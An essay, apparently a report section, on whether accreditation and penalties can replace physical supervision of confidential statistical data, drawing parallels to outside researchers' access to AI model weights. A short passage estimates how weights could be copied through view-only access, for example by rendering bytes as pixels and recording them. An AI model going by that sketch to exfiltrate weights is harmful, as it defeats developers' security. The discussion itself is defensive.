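# Researcher accreditation and legal penalties as substitutes for physical supervision

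## Background: supervised access to confidential data and to model weights

Statistical agencies and other public bodies let some outside researchers analyse detailed records about people and firms. An agency can protect these records by controlling where researchers work, for instance with a locked room, cameras and a member of staff on site. It can also seek assurance about the researchers themselves through background checks, training, signed undertakings and possible criminal charges. According to the substitution argument, stronger assurance about the people using a resource allows weaker physical supervision at the same overall risk. Agencies in Britain and the United States already let some approved researchers work from home. AI developers face a related choice about outsiders who want to study a model's inner workings, but the theft of a single copy of the model can cause all the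 harm that supervision is meant to prevent.

### Why agencies hold detailed records back

Most official statistics are published as totals and averages. An economist who wants to follow the same firms through a recession needs the individual records behind those totals, called microdata. Title 13 of the U.S. Code makes it illegal to disclose confidential records from the Census Bureau's surveys and censuses. The Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) adds that if such records came out, even by accident, fewer people and firms would cooperate with the next survey.

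Deleting names and addresses does not make confidential records safe to publish. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) gives the example of a friend who mentions that she answered the Labour Force Survey, a British survey about work. Anyone who knows her age, occupation, education, marital status and industry could probably find her record and read her other answers. The paper also cites Latanya Sweeney's calculation that date of birth, sex and postal code together single out 87% of the people in US census records. Firms are even harder to disguise, because their size and industry identify them and economists can hardly do without either variable.

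The danger of re-identification is easy to overstate, though. In 2014 Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change asked data experts and members of the public to identify individuals in a file it had altered to protect them. Nobody succeeded, but some participants wrongly believed they had, and the department withheld the file because it feared damage to its reputation. An agency in that position can blur the records further and release them, or leave them detailed and control how researchers use them. Agencies use safe rooms and remote access for records that would lose their value if blurred.

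### The safe room and the remote screen

A safe room is a controlled room where researchers must be physically present to use confidential material. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, has safe rooms at its offices in Hampshire and South Wales. Approved researchers can book a terminal there on weekdays between nine and four, according to ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service*. Many researchers can avoid the journey by using SafePods, most of which are at universities. *The SafePod Network*, by the research funder ADR UK, describes a SafePod as a small room with controlled door access and closed-circuit television.

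The American counterpart is a network of more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC), which the Census Bureau runs with partner institutions. Researchers must each badge in, even when they enter behind a colleague, and may not hold the door for a cleaner or for another researcher who has forgotten a badge. Staff must clear any results, including handwritten notes, before anyone takes them out.

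According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*, the survey and tax records are stored on servers in Bowie, Maryland, and the researcher in the room uses a thin client, a simple computer that displays what the server sends and passes back keystrokes and mouse movements. Remote access lets researchers work this way from other places, using material that stays on a central server, without receiving a copy. *Confidentiality and linked data* describes the researcher as having only a "window" onto the data.

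ONS gives each project one of three access levels, based on the most restricted dataset in the project. Level 1 confines the work to a safe room, a SafePod or a similar supervised facility. Level 2 also permits the secure office of an organisation that ONS has approved, and Level 3 adds the researcher's home. In the United States, each agency decides for its own data. The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* lists the Bureau of Economic Analysis among the agencies that permit home access, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics among those that do not, although all three share one computer system and one procedure for swearing in researchers. Even with agencies that permit home access, researchers new to the network must begin their first project in a physical lab.

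### The Five Safes

Data holders in many countries use the Five Safes framework to discuss decisions about access to confidential data. The framework began at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), whose board received a proposal at the start of 2003 for a virtual research data centre where academics could analyse sensitive microdata. The proposal came with a scheme that divided confidentiality management into projects, people, settings and outputs, as Ritchie and Green recount in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*. A fifth dimension, data, followed in 2007 so that the scheme could also cover files from which an agency had removed identifying detail. Statistics New Zealand suggested the name "Five Safes" around 2012.

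Ritchie, in *The 'Five Safes'*, attaches a question to each dimension. The table paraphrases the questions and adds typical controls.

| Dimension | Question | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Review of the research proposal |
| People | Will these researchers handle the data as they should? | Accreditation, training, licences |
| Settings | How far does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | Safe rooms, cameras, blocked downloads |
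| Data | Could the records themselves reveal who someone is? | Removal of names, coarser geography |
| Outputs | Could the results give anyone away? | Staff checks before release |

"Safe" is a matter of degree on each of the five dimensions, and a data holder can set them differently as long as the whole arrangement is acceptable. Anyone can use open data on the internet for any purpose, so the data have to be fully anonymous. A research data centre leaves the records nearly intact and relies on strict control of the other four dimensions. The dispute over substitution is about how far a data holder can relax one control because it has tightened another.

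Accreditation, the formal approval of a named person to use restricted material, belongs to the people dimension. Supervision is part of the settings dimension, where Ritchie and Green group physical restrictions on users with IT that prevents unauthorised use. That grouping is too coarse for judging home working, because a researcher who moves from a safe room to a room at home leaves behind most of the physical restrictions but keeps most of the IT controls.

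### Physical supervision and technical containment

Physical supervision means controlling where a researcher sits, who else is present and what anyone can carry in or out. Technical containment means controls built into the computer system, such as blocked downloads and checked outputs. The Census Bureau's rules for its research network show which of these controls still apply when a researcher works from home.

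| Control | Research data centre | Approved home |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Census Bureau servers | Census Bureau servers |
| Internet and downloads during a session | Blocked | Blocked |
| Logging of the user's activity | Yes | Yes |
| Review of results before release | Yes | Yes |
| Machine | Thin client in the lab | Researcher's own computer |
| Entry | Badge reader and intrusion alarm | Workspace that the researcher secures |
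| Observation of the room | Cameras and an on-site administrator | Video inspection at least once a year |
| Phones | Permitted, with limits on use | Forbidden |

The first four rows, which cover how a file could leave the server, are the same at home as in the lab. But when researchers work at home, the Bureau gives up most of its knowledge of what happens in front of the screen. Under the 2026 handbook, researchers in the lab may keep a phone and play downloaded music on it, in a room with cameras. The phone rule is stricter at home, but a server log cannot record someone photographing the display or a relative reading it, so between inspections the Bureau depends largely on the researcher's word.

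Containment is also slightly weaker on a personal computer, which can run other software, including software its owner doesn't know about, whereas a thin client only shows a picture and relays input. Unlike the Census Bureau, ONS requires home users to work on their organisation's device, through its secure network, from one registered address in the UK.

### What model weights are and why researchers want them

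A large AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers using huge quantities of text and other material to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters by which a model processes inputs and generates outputs.

The weights contain the result of nearly all the expensive work of building a model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run the model. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture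 from the weights, and put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

Outside researchers have good reasons to want more access to a model than a chat window provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access lets a researcher send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access lets the researcher see some of the model's internals or train it further on chosen data. White-box access covers all of the model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, and its gradients, which measure how a result would change if the model's internal numbers changed slightly. It also lets the researcher decide what further training should reward.

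The depth of access matters because a model can have a dangerous ability that ordinary questions fail to bring out. Further training on suitable data or direct intervention in the activations may expose it. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Yet most outside evaluators get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some research on how models work internally, and on keeping them to their developers' intentions, requires access to the parameters.

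For some of this work, a researcher can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and study it without supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. But anyone who wants to examine the internals of the newest closed model before its release still needs the developer's permission.

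Evaluators can be allowed to study a model without receiving a copy of its weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which an evaluator can use some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and they mention evaluation on the developer's premises as another option. These arrangements resemble remote access and the safe room. They protect the weights only partly, because activations and gradients carry information about the weights, and an evaluator with enough of them might reconstruct parts of the model.

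The size of the weights file gives some protection against copying. RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. A screen showing 10,000 hexadecimal digits displays 5,000 bytes, so a spy photographing one such screen every second would need more than six years to copy a terabyte. If the spy could make the system display the bytes as coloured pixels on a high-resolution screen, and record the picture without loss, copying a terabyte would take about eleven hours. View-only access therefore protects the weights only if the system also limits what a researcher can make it display.

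### Why a stolen copy cannot be recalled

Copying a file leaves the original where it was, and the copy works just as well. A developer's usual controls, such as suspending an account, filtering requests or watching for abuse, run on its own servers and do not affect a copy on someone else's. Tse and colleagues explain that when a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see what people do with the model, users can train the safeguards away, and a single altered version can spread to many other users. A thief who keeps the file private limits the number of users, but the developer still cannot get it back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

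Neither leaked medical records nor stolen model weights can be recalled, and the theft of an entire confidential database would do lasting harm to everyone in it. But the harm from leaked records grows with the number taken. A researcher who photographs twenty records exposes twenty people, and the agency may catch the breach before it reaches two thousand. A small fragment of a model's weights is of little use to anyone, while a complete copy gives the thief the whole model. Early detection is very valuable in both cases, but for weights it has to come before the copy is complete.

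The researchers who might cause such losses also differ. One forgets a rule, another looks up a neighbour out of curiosity, a third means to sell what he can take, and a fourth is acting for a government that pays or threatens her. In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) grant that remote systems reduce the risk of losing a whole file, but argue that they protect far less than a secure room against a user who sets out to defeat them. They also point out that some security service staff betray their employers despite expensive vetting. Can trusting the researcher replace physical supervision, and if so, against which of these threats?

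## The argument that trusted people need less supervision

Services that let researchers leave the supervised room generally accept that something has to make up for the loss. *Developing canonical 'safe researcher' training materials for trusted research environments* describes remote desktops as having fewer physical controls than safe rooms, and calls for other safeguards to replace them, including mandatory training. According to the UK Data Service's *SecureLab working from home*, anyone who wants to use its remote system, SecureLab, from home must meet extra conditions that offset the extra risk. Written out in full, the substitution argument behind such exchanges runs as follows:

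1. What matters is the overall risk of an access arrangement, not the strength of any single control.
2. Safety is a matter of degree on each dimension of the Five Safes, so a data holder can relax one control and tighten another.
3. Most breaches by approved researchers are mistakes or shortcuts, not thefts.
4. Training and sanctions make mistakes and shortcuts rarer.
5. A data holder that trains its researchers and can punish them can therefore relax the setting without raising the overall risk.

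Most of the material for this argument comes from Felix Ritchie, an economist at the University of the West of England, and his co-authors.

### Controls that count separately and together

Ritchie calls the dimensions of the Five Safes "joint but several". Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016), in *Five Safes*, illustrate this with an agency deciding whether researchers may use a dataset for epidemiology. An official who answers that it depends on the facility has confused two questions, because the location of the research doesn't affect whether it is proper. The official should assume that suitable facilities and training can be arranged, decide whether the project is acceptable, and only then consider the facility. Finally, the agency considers all the answers together and may still refuse, for instance because no secure facility exists.

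Because only the arrangement as a whole has to be acceptable, an agency can offer one survey in several forms. *Using the Five Safes*, a guide on the framework's website, describes one form, the scientific use file, which a researcher downloads under licence and analyses on her own machine. Since researchers can be careless, the agency removes more detail from this file than from data used in a research data centre, but less than from a file published to everyone.

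Here, as with open data and research data centres, agencies trade detail in the data against control over how people use it, rather than trading controls on people against controls on settings. Desai and colleagues observe that the controls on projects, people, settings and outputs tend to tighten and loosen together. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, rate a secure facility "high" on all four. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, say that an agency can weaken some controls if it makes others stricter. But their example is giving detailed data to trusted people under close oversight, and they note that agencies still debate the safety of remote systems, where oversight is incomplete. The framework allows agencies to consider replacing supervision with trust, but whether they should do so depends on how researchers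 behave.

### The virtuous circle

Desai and colleagues hold that most breaches in academic research are mistakes, and that most of the rest are shortcuts by people who find a rule inconvenient and have no wish to identify anyone. If so, a strict setting can itself do harm, because it gives researchers more reason to look for a way round it. Desai and colleagues describe a case from their own experience in which researchers could use a file only on a restricted server and had to destroy every copy, including backups, when the project ended. To keep the file out of the nightly backup, they had to load and remove it every working day. Forgetting once would have left a copy that the agreement did not allow.

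The authors conclude that this creates what they call a virtuous circle. Researchers who understand the reasons for the rules are more trustworthy, so the service can give them a more tolerant system, which leaves them with less cause to break rules. The idea goes back at least to *Effective researcher management* (Desai and Ritchie, 2010), which warned that designers with a low view of human behaviour can bring about the outcomes they fear.

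*Addressing the human factor in data access* (Ritchie and Welpton, 2014) gives the fullest account. It contrasts the virtuous circle with a "policing" approach, in which the data holder spells out the rules and penalties, does not disclose how well it can monitor people, and assumes that they will do only what it can check. ONS's first remote facility, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, gave up this approach during its first year because the training sessions were antagonising researchers. SecureLab, which opened in 2011, never adopted it. Trainers at both facilities told researchers that mistakes were likely and rewarded those who admitted them. They also acknowledged that staff could not watch everyone all the time, as SecureLab had about 600 users and a small staff. They stressed that one person's misconduct could lead to hundreds of colleagues losing access. According to Ritchie and Welpton,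 researchers began to police themselves and occasionally reported each other for minor infringements.

The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Ritchie and Welpton say the two facilities ran at between a tenth and a third of the cost of comparable ones in other rich countries, a figure they take from personal discussions with facility managers. Low cost is an advantage, but it doesn't indicate how often researchers broke the rules. Wiltshire, Parker and González Ribao (2025), who are building a training course for German researchers, concede in *ASSURED* that nobody has formally studied how such training affects behaviour. Staff at data services believe that trained researchers make fewer harmful mistakes. Even a fall in recorded breaches would be hard to interpret, because a service that supervises less also detects fewer of the breaches that occur.

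Peer pressure may also weaken when researchers work from home. Ritchie and Welpton expect it to work best among people who share a discipline and an employer, such as the forty or so SecureLab users at the Centre for Economic Performance. A researcher at home still cares what her colleagues think of her, but they are less likely to notice what she does.

The virtuous circle mainly concerns people who break rules out of frustration. Someone who means to sell the records has a different motive, and a more tolerant system only makes that easier to do. Ritchie and Welpton acknowledge limits of this kind, noting that a shop's loyalty-card data have commercial value and that a defence ministry may come under cyber-attack however well it trains its staff.

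### A worked example

The premise about mistakes and shortcuts concerns how many breaches of each kind occur. Overall risk also depends on how much harm each breach does, so all four premises can be true and the conclusion still false.

Suppose that a service has 1,000 researchers. A mistake that gets past its controls costs 1 unit of harm, and a successful theft costs H units. The expected loss in a year is then:

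expected loss = 1,000 × (mistake rate × share of mistakes that get through + theft attempt rate × share of attempts that succeed × H)

In the safe room, 2% of the 1,000 researchers make a mistake each year. Of those 20 mistakes, 10% get through, causing a loss of 2 units. Each year 0.01% of researchers attempt a theft, which is one attempt a decade, and 10% of attempts succeed. If H is the loss from a successful theft, the expected annual loss is 2 + 0.01H.

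The service now accredits its researchers and lets them work remotely. Training cuts the mistake rate to 0.5%, which gives 5 mistakes, but with nobody in the room 20% of them get through and cause a loss of 1 unit. Accreditation halves the rate of attempted theft to 0.005%, but half of the attempts now succeed. The total expected loss is 1 + 0.025H.

Moving from the safe room to remote access halves the loss from mistakes and multiplies the loss from theft by two and a half. Remote access has the lower total loss only while H, the harm from a theft relative to the harm from a mistake, is below about 67. If a theft does 10 times as much harm as a mistake, the remote service loses 1.25 units a year against 2.1 for the safe room, and the substitution argument holds. If a theft does 1,000 times as much harm, the remote service loses 26 units a year against 12 for the safe room.

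Different numbers would move the threshold, but one exists whenever going remote reduces the loss from mistakes and increases the loss from theft. When H is large, mistakes hardly matter, so going remote is better only if accreditation deters thieves by at least as much as the move helps them. In the example, a thief becomes five times as likely to succeed, so accreditation would have to prevent about four in five attempts to offset this, but it prevents only one in two.

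A clean record would not show which side of the threshold the service was on. On these numbers, the safe room has a successful theft once a century on average and the remote service has one every forty years, so either would probably go two decades without one.

The size of H also affects how much a service should plan for worst cases. Ritchie, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-based, default-open, risk-managed, user-centred data access*, criticise data holders for planning around theoretical worst cases and ignoring the evidence on how researchers actually use data. This criticism is sound when H is small, because a service preoccupied with theft may neglect the mistakes that cause most of its losses. At H = 1,000, however, theft accounts for 25 of the remote service's 26 units, so planning for this rare case addresses most of the harm. H is near the low end of this scale for a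 photograph of twenty records and near the high end for a complete copy of a frontier model's weights.

Green and Ritchie would object to the whole exercise. They give five reasons for not putting numbers on the Five Safes:

- The dimensions have no common unit, and most have no good unit of their own.
- The effect of one control depends on the others.
- Moving from one kind of access to another changes the kind of risk as well as its amount.
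- The inputs to any model are subjective, and some are unknowable, such as the likelihood that an authorised user will sell market-sensitive information.
- People change their behaviour in response to the system around them.

These are good reasons not to treat 67 as a finding, but a data holder still has to make the comparison. A service that lets its researchers work from home has judged that the extra thefts will not outweigh the mistakes it avoids, even if nobody wrote the judgement down. When H is large, that judgement depends mostly on how many people will attempt a theft, which is the sort of quantity that Green and Ritchie call unknowable.

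### A graphic equaliser or a house of cards

Supporters of the Five Safes sometimes liken it to a graphic equaliser, which has sliders that raise or lower different bands of sound. Culnane and colleagues think a house of cards is a better comparison, because the failure of one control can cause others to fail. If a service wrongly trusts a researcher, she can describe a respectable project and then carry out a different one. She can also get round a remote system's protections, for example by capturing her screen. If the service relies on researchers to check their own results, she can release whatever she likes, and banning her afterwards does not undo the harm.

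Their argument is deliberately asymmetric. They find it hard to see how a bad decision about a project could make a researcher untrustworthy, whereas a bad decision about a researcher could undermine every other control. If they are right, the people dimension is a poor one to rely on more heavily.

Culnane and colleagues say, however, that a highly motivated attacker in a secure room could take out only roughly as much information as she could remember. The room still limits what she can take after the judgement about her has failed, so the image of a collapsing house does not fit it well. The weakness they attribute to the framework in general is mainly a weakness of remote access, and this gives a data holder a reason to keep the room.

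Green and Ritchie reply that Culnane and colleagues attack a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard and then showing that nobody can define one. The reply has some force, because Culnane and colleagues spend several pages arguing that the word "safe" is falsely reassuring, although Desai and colleagues had already explained that they meant a measure and not a state. But the house of cards argument concerns how controls depend on each other, and it would hold even if everyone agreed that safety comes in degrees.

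On dependence, Green and Ritchie are closer to their critics than the exchange suggests. Desai and colleagues had made the independence of the dimensions a founding principle, by which they meant chiefly that an official should be able to think about one at a time. Green and Ritchie insist that the dimensions are not independent in their effects. A simple trade-off, they write, assumes that people and settings contribute separately to safe use:

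safe use = f(people, setting)

They argue that the true relation is closer to this, where the vertical bar means "given":

safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

How reliably people behave and how well a setting works depend on each other. For instance, a researcher may be more likely to make a mistake on one IT system than on another, and IT controls may work only if users have had the right training. A data holder therefore cannot loosen the controls on the setting and assume that people will behave as reliably as before.

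The two camps disagree about whether lighter supervision would make people safer. Culnane and colleagues point out that many breaches come from curiosity, as when someone looks up a neighbour or a former partner, and that the temptation grows when discovery is unlikely. They therefore hold that regular audits make people safer and a laxer setting makes them less safe. The virtuous circle argument implies the opposite. Both effects could be real, since some people are annoyed by rules and others are tempted by opportunity.

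Much depends on which control the service relaxes. A search for a neighbour's record can leave a trace in the system's log wherever the researcher works, and this will deter her if she believes that somebody reads the log. Desai and colleagues think that electronic audit can be much more effective than physical supervision, and report that in their experience nobody regularly monitors the cameras. A service with good logs may therefore lose little by letting a curious researcher work from home. It loses more if a researcher photographs the screen, because no log records that, while a camera in the room may keep a recording even if nobody is watching.

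### Substitutes or layers

Culnane and colleagues also argue that the Five Safes framework discourages defence in depth, the practice of using several controls so that no single failure lets an attacker through. An organisation following this practice would welcome better assurance about researchers but keep its cameras.

So far, the worked example has compared a safe room without accreditation to remote access with accreditation. The table adds the other two combinations, on the assumption that accreditation has the same effect on behaviour in both settings.

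| Arrangement | Expected loss | H = 10 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, no accreditation | 4 + 0.05H | 4.5 | 54 |
| Safe room, no accreditation | 2 + 0.01H | 2.1 | 12 |
| Remote, with accreditation | 1 + 0.025H | 1.25 | 26 |
| Safe room, with accreditation | 0.5 + 0.005H | 0.55 | 5.5 |

The accredited safe room has the lowest loss at every value of H. A believer in the virtuous circle could object that training does less good in a strict room, where researchers are more frustrated. But even if accreditation only halved attempted thefts in the room and did nothing to reduce mistakes, the loss there would be 2 + 0.005H, which is still lower than the loss for accredited remote access when H is above 50.

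Real services already approve or swear in the people who use their safe rooms, so letting a researcher work from home removes the room's supervision without adding accreditation. In the table, this is a move from the last row to the row above, which adds 0.7 units of expected loss at H = 10 and 20.5 at H = 1,000. Working from home does not make the researcher more trustworthy, though her conduct in the room may have given the service some evidence about her.

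The new conditions for home working also add little assurance about the person. The UK Data Service asks each researcher to sign a homeworking agreement, but it also requires a device that the researcher's institution owns and manages, forbids access from abroad and rules out home working for some projects. Most of these conditions make the setting more secure or limit the potential harm.

Home working can still be a reasonable choice. Safe rooms are expensive to run and take time to reach, and some useful research never happens because of them. A service could reasonably accept 0.7 units of extra loss to avoid those drawbacks. But it would then be arguing that the benefits justify a higher risk, not that the risk is the same. Bailie and Gong draw this distinction when they observe that users of the Five Safes often let a project of great public interest offset weaker controls elsewhere.

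Bailie and Gong would rather use the framework to judge whether a flow of data is appropriate than to add up risks. This avoids the dispute over how the five dimensions combine, but it doesn't help the substitution argument, which depends on a claim about total risk.

### Trusted users who never see the records

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on the health records of more than 58 million people in England, accredits its users but does not show them the records. The Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* explains the design. Users must pass the same training as ONS's researchers, sign an agreement, and show that they have done good research and can program. They write their analysis as code and test it on dummy data. The platform runs the code on the real records, inside the secure servers of the companies that store them for family doctors, and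 the researcher sees only aggregated results. Two people independently check those results before release. The public can read a log of all the code that researchers run on patient data.

The researcher can do all this from a remote desktop, so OpenSAFELY has given up the safe room as completely as any home-working scheme. The system's design, rather than accreditation, makes up for the loss of the room. It removes most of what a supervisor would have been guarding, so someone who photographed the screen would get a table of results and no patient's record. In the terms of the worked example, technical containment lowers the share of attempted thefts that succeed. If that share fell from 50% to the safe room's 10%, accredited remote access would have an expected loss of 1 + 0.005H. At every value of H, that would be less than the unaccredited room's expected loss and only half a unit more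 than the accredited room's.

This protection restricts researchers, who cannot scroll through the records to find out why a result looks odd and can use only variables that the platform has defined in advance. OpenSAFELY still depends on trusting some people. A few of its engineers and other staff can see individual patients' records with the direct identifiers removed, and developers at the companies that store the records can see the raw data.

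## What accreditation certifies and what services relax in return

OpenSAFELY requires its users to complete training that is part of a wider British scheme for approving researchers. The American counterpart is special sworn status, which the Census Bureau grants to outsiders, who swear its confidentiality oath and face the same penalties as its staff. The two schemes check different things about researchers, and neither entitles them to work from home.

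### Accreditation under the Digital Economy Act

Section 64 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* allows public authorities in the UK to share records with researchers, except for records that health and social care bodies hold in connection with those services. Six conditions apply if the records are about particular people or companies. Someone must first remove the names and make it unlikely that anyone could identify those people or companies. Those who prepare the records must take reasonable steps to prevent leaks and have regard to a code of practice, and only they or the public authority may release the result. The UK Statistics Authority, whose executive office is ONS, must accredit the research. It must also accredit the "processors" who prepare and store the records and every person who receives or uses them.

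The UK Statistics Authority had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, 12 processing environments and nearly 1,300 projects by July 2026, according to its *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* (2026). The older Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 provides a second route to data that the Authority itself holds, with the same requirements for researchers.

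Section 71 of the 2017 Act requires research to be in the public interest and a processor to be "a fit and proper person". Parliament set no such test for researchers and left the UK Statistics Authority to decide what to ask of them. One reason may be that processors link and clean records that still carry names, while researchers see only the de-identified result. The Authority's 2018 *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* likewise calls for security clearance for processors' staff but not for researchers. Even the test for processors is mostly about capability, since applicants meet it with evidence of their skills, infrastructure, policies and compliance with the law.

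ONS requires a researcher to have either a degree with a substantial proportion of mathematics or statistics, at lower second-class honours or better, or at least three years' experience of quantitative research. After ONS has confirmed this, she takes Safe Researcher Training, a free course on data security, personal responsibility, the Five Safes and statistical disclosure control (making sure that published results do not identify anyone), and must pass a test at the end. She then accepts a declaration committing her to protect confidentiality, and the Authority puts her name on a public register unless it agrees to leave her off.

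ONS commissioned the course in 2017. Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook's blog post *Teaching researchers about data protection law* describes it as the only accredited training for researchers under the Act. The post lists the UK Data Archive, the tax authority and the Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency among the bodies that require the course.

Full accreditation lasts five years. To renew it, a researcher must have her qualifications or experience confirmed again and retake the test. Someone who does not yet qualify can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague at the same organisation agrees to oversee all her projects and to accept responsibility if she breaks her declaration.

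The Research Accreditation Panel oversees accreditation for the UK Statistics Authority. Its members are mainly senior researchers and officials from departments that supply data, and Paul Boyle, vice-chancellor of Swansea University, chairs it. Under the June 2026 terms of reference in the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel*, the panel receives regular updates from the organisations that accredit researchers and advises them on their procedures, rather than examining researchers itself. It decides whether to accredit processors and the projects that others refer to it. Routine projects go through a standard checklist instead.

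The panel deals with individual researchers mainly when something has gone wrong. It receives a report and advises the Authority on whether to withdraw the researcher's accreditation. The grounds include breaking a data access agreement, lying on the application, failing to complete the training, and negligently letting an unaccredited person see identifiable data. The Authority may pass her details to the other accredited processors, so she can lose access to their services after a lapse at one. She can appeal, but under the panel's terms an appeal succeeds only if the original assessment departed from procedure or was otherwise irregular. The terms require ONS's chief security officer to join the committee when a processor appeals, but not when a researcher does.

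The criteria may soon change. In a consultation that closed on 23 October 2026, the UK Statistics Authority proposed accepting two years of research experience instead of three, and degrees with training in mixed methods, not only in statistics. The draft would make training on safe handling compulsory for everyone, as ONS already does in practice. Processors would have to block access from outside the UK and try to detect users who disguise their location. The draft still would not require background investigations of researchers.

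### Special sworn status

The American scheme grew out of a power to take on temporary staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*, section 23(c) of Title 13 lets the Census Bureau use outsiders, including employees of private organisations, to help with its work if they swear to observe its confidentiality rules. Legally, then, an economist in a research data center is there to assist the Bureau. Her project must promise some benefit to the Bureau's own programmes, and the Bureau tells researchers in its handbook that nobody has a right to the appointment.

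The Bureau considers her competence when it reviews the project. At least two subject experts read each proposal, and reviewers ask whether the team has the expertise to carry it out. Only after approving the project does the Bureau investigate the researcher herself, in three phases that the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes:

1. She completes paperwork and online training and provides fingerprints and a notarised document.
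2. She fills in an online background check covering where she has lived, studied and worked, her foreign travel and her references.
3. She attends an interview.

The Bureau does the first review. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a part of the Defense Department that investigates people's backgrounds, conducts the interview and the final review. The Bureau advises applicants to allow at least three or four months. The forms listed in the Federal Register's *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2023) include the federal questionnaire for positions of public trust, a credit release and, for foreign nationals, a residence history.

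Every applicant must have the backing of a US institution and must have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months. The residence rule applies to citizens too, so an American who has just spent three years at Oxford fails it. A French economist who spent those years in Michigan passes, although her application takes longer. The rule probably has more to do with whether American investigators can check what an applicant has been doing than with allegiance.

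Once sworn in, the researcher must keep living in the United States and may never work on her project from overseas. If she works abroad for three months or more, the Bureau suspends her status. She must report changes of address, citizenship or visa, and on one of its forms the Bureau also asks for an update on her travel twice a year. She renews her status at the start of each fiscal year and takes annual courses on data stewardship, cybersecurity, and the laws on census and tax records. Researchers whose projects don't use tax records still take the tax course, because they might see some in a shared lab. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life.

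In 2026, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis consulted the public on a proposal to extend their existing set of data security forms and courses. The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026) gives the closing date as 8 September. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau and BEA Seek Public Input on Data Security Requirements* (2026), an article by a training company, reports that the agencies estimated the paperwork and training would take 433 minutes per response for the Census Bureau and 57 minutes for the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The 2023 notice had put these figures at six hours and three hours. The agencies asked whether the estimates were accurate, whether the information was useful and how they could reduce the burden, but they did not ask who should be allowed to work from home.

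### Competence and loyalty

Accreditation can certify that a researcher is competent, meaning she knows how to handle confidential records and check her results. It can also certify that she is loyal, meaning she is unlikely to misuse her access on purpose, whether for money, out of resentment or on someone else's behalf. Checks on competence mainly address mistakes, and checks on loyalty mainly address theft. The table shows the evidence each scheme collects.

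| Evidence | UK accreditation | US special sworn status |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to do the research | Degree or three years' experience | Expert review of the project and team |
| Knowledge of the rules | Course and test, with a new test every five years | Courses every year |
| Identity | Check during the application | Fingerprints and a notarised document |
| Past conduct | Whatever the applicant discloses | Background investigation and interview |
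| Money and foreign ties | None required | Credit release, travel and residence history |
| Changes after approval | No routine check before renewal | Travel updates twice a year |

British accreditation certifies that researchers are competent and has them promise to behave properly. Applicants must include anything they think "adds or detracts from the application", but a researcher with large debts could decide the debts were irrelevant, and one who planned to sell records would be unlikely to disclose the plan. Either could have a good statistics degree and pass the test.

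The people dimension of the Five Safes concerns behaviour, and Desai and colleagues say that statistical skill matters to the data holder only indirectly. Someone with too little technical ability may misunderstand the training and break confidentiality by accident, or may become frustrated with the analysis and be tempted to share their access with an unauthorised person. The British entry requirements make both problems less likely, but they measure behaviour only through skill.

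Seniority is an even weaker proxy. Decades of publications show that a distinguished professor can produce good research, but they are little evidence of whether she locks her screen when she leaves her desk, even if she has a reputation to lose. Seniority may even make her a greater risk. If assistants have done her programming for twenty years, she may find the analysis as frustrating as any beginner would, and lending an assistant her password may seem natural. The assistant may find it hard to refuse and harder still to report her. ONS partly guards against the "good professor" assumption that senior researchers are safe users by requiring professors to take the same test as everyone else. Provisional accreditation relies more heavily on this assumption, because the supervisor who answers for a junior colleague must be fully accredited but does not have to show that she has ever supervised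 anyone carefully.

Special sworn status does more to certify loyalty. Fingerprints can reveal a criminal record, a credit report can reveal financial trouble, and an interviewer can ask about gaps in a person's history. These checks can find only problems that have already left a trace, so they can't detect a debt or grievance that a researcher acquires in her second year. The annual renewal in the Bureau's handbook consists of training, with no new investigation, and the twice-yearly form covers her contact details and travel.

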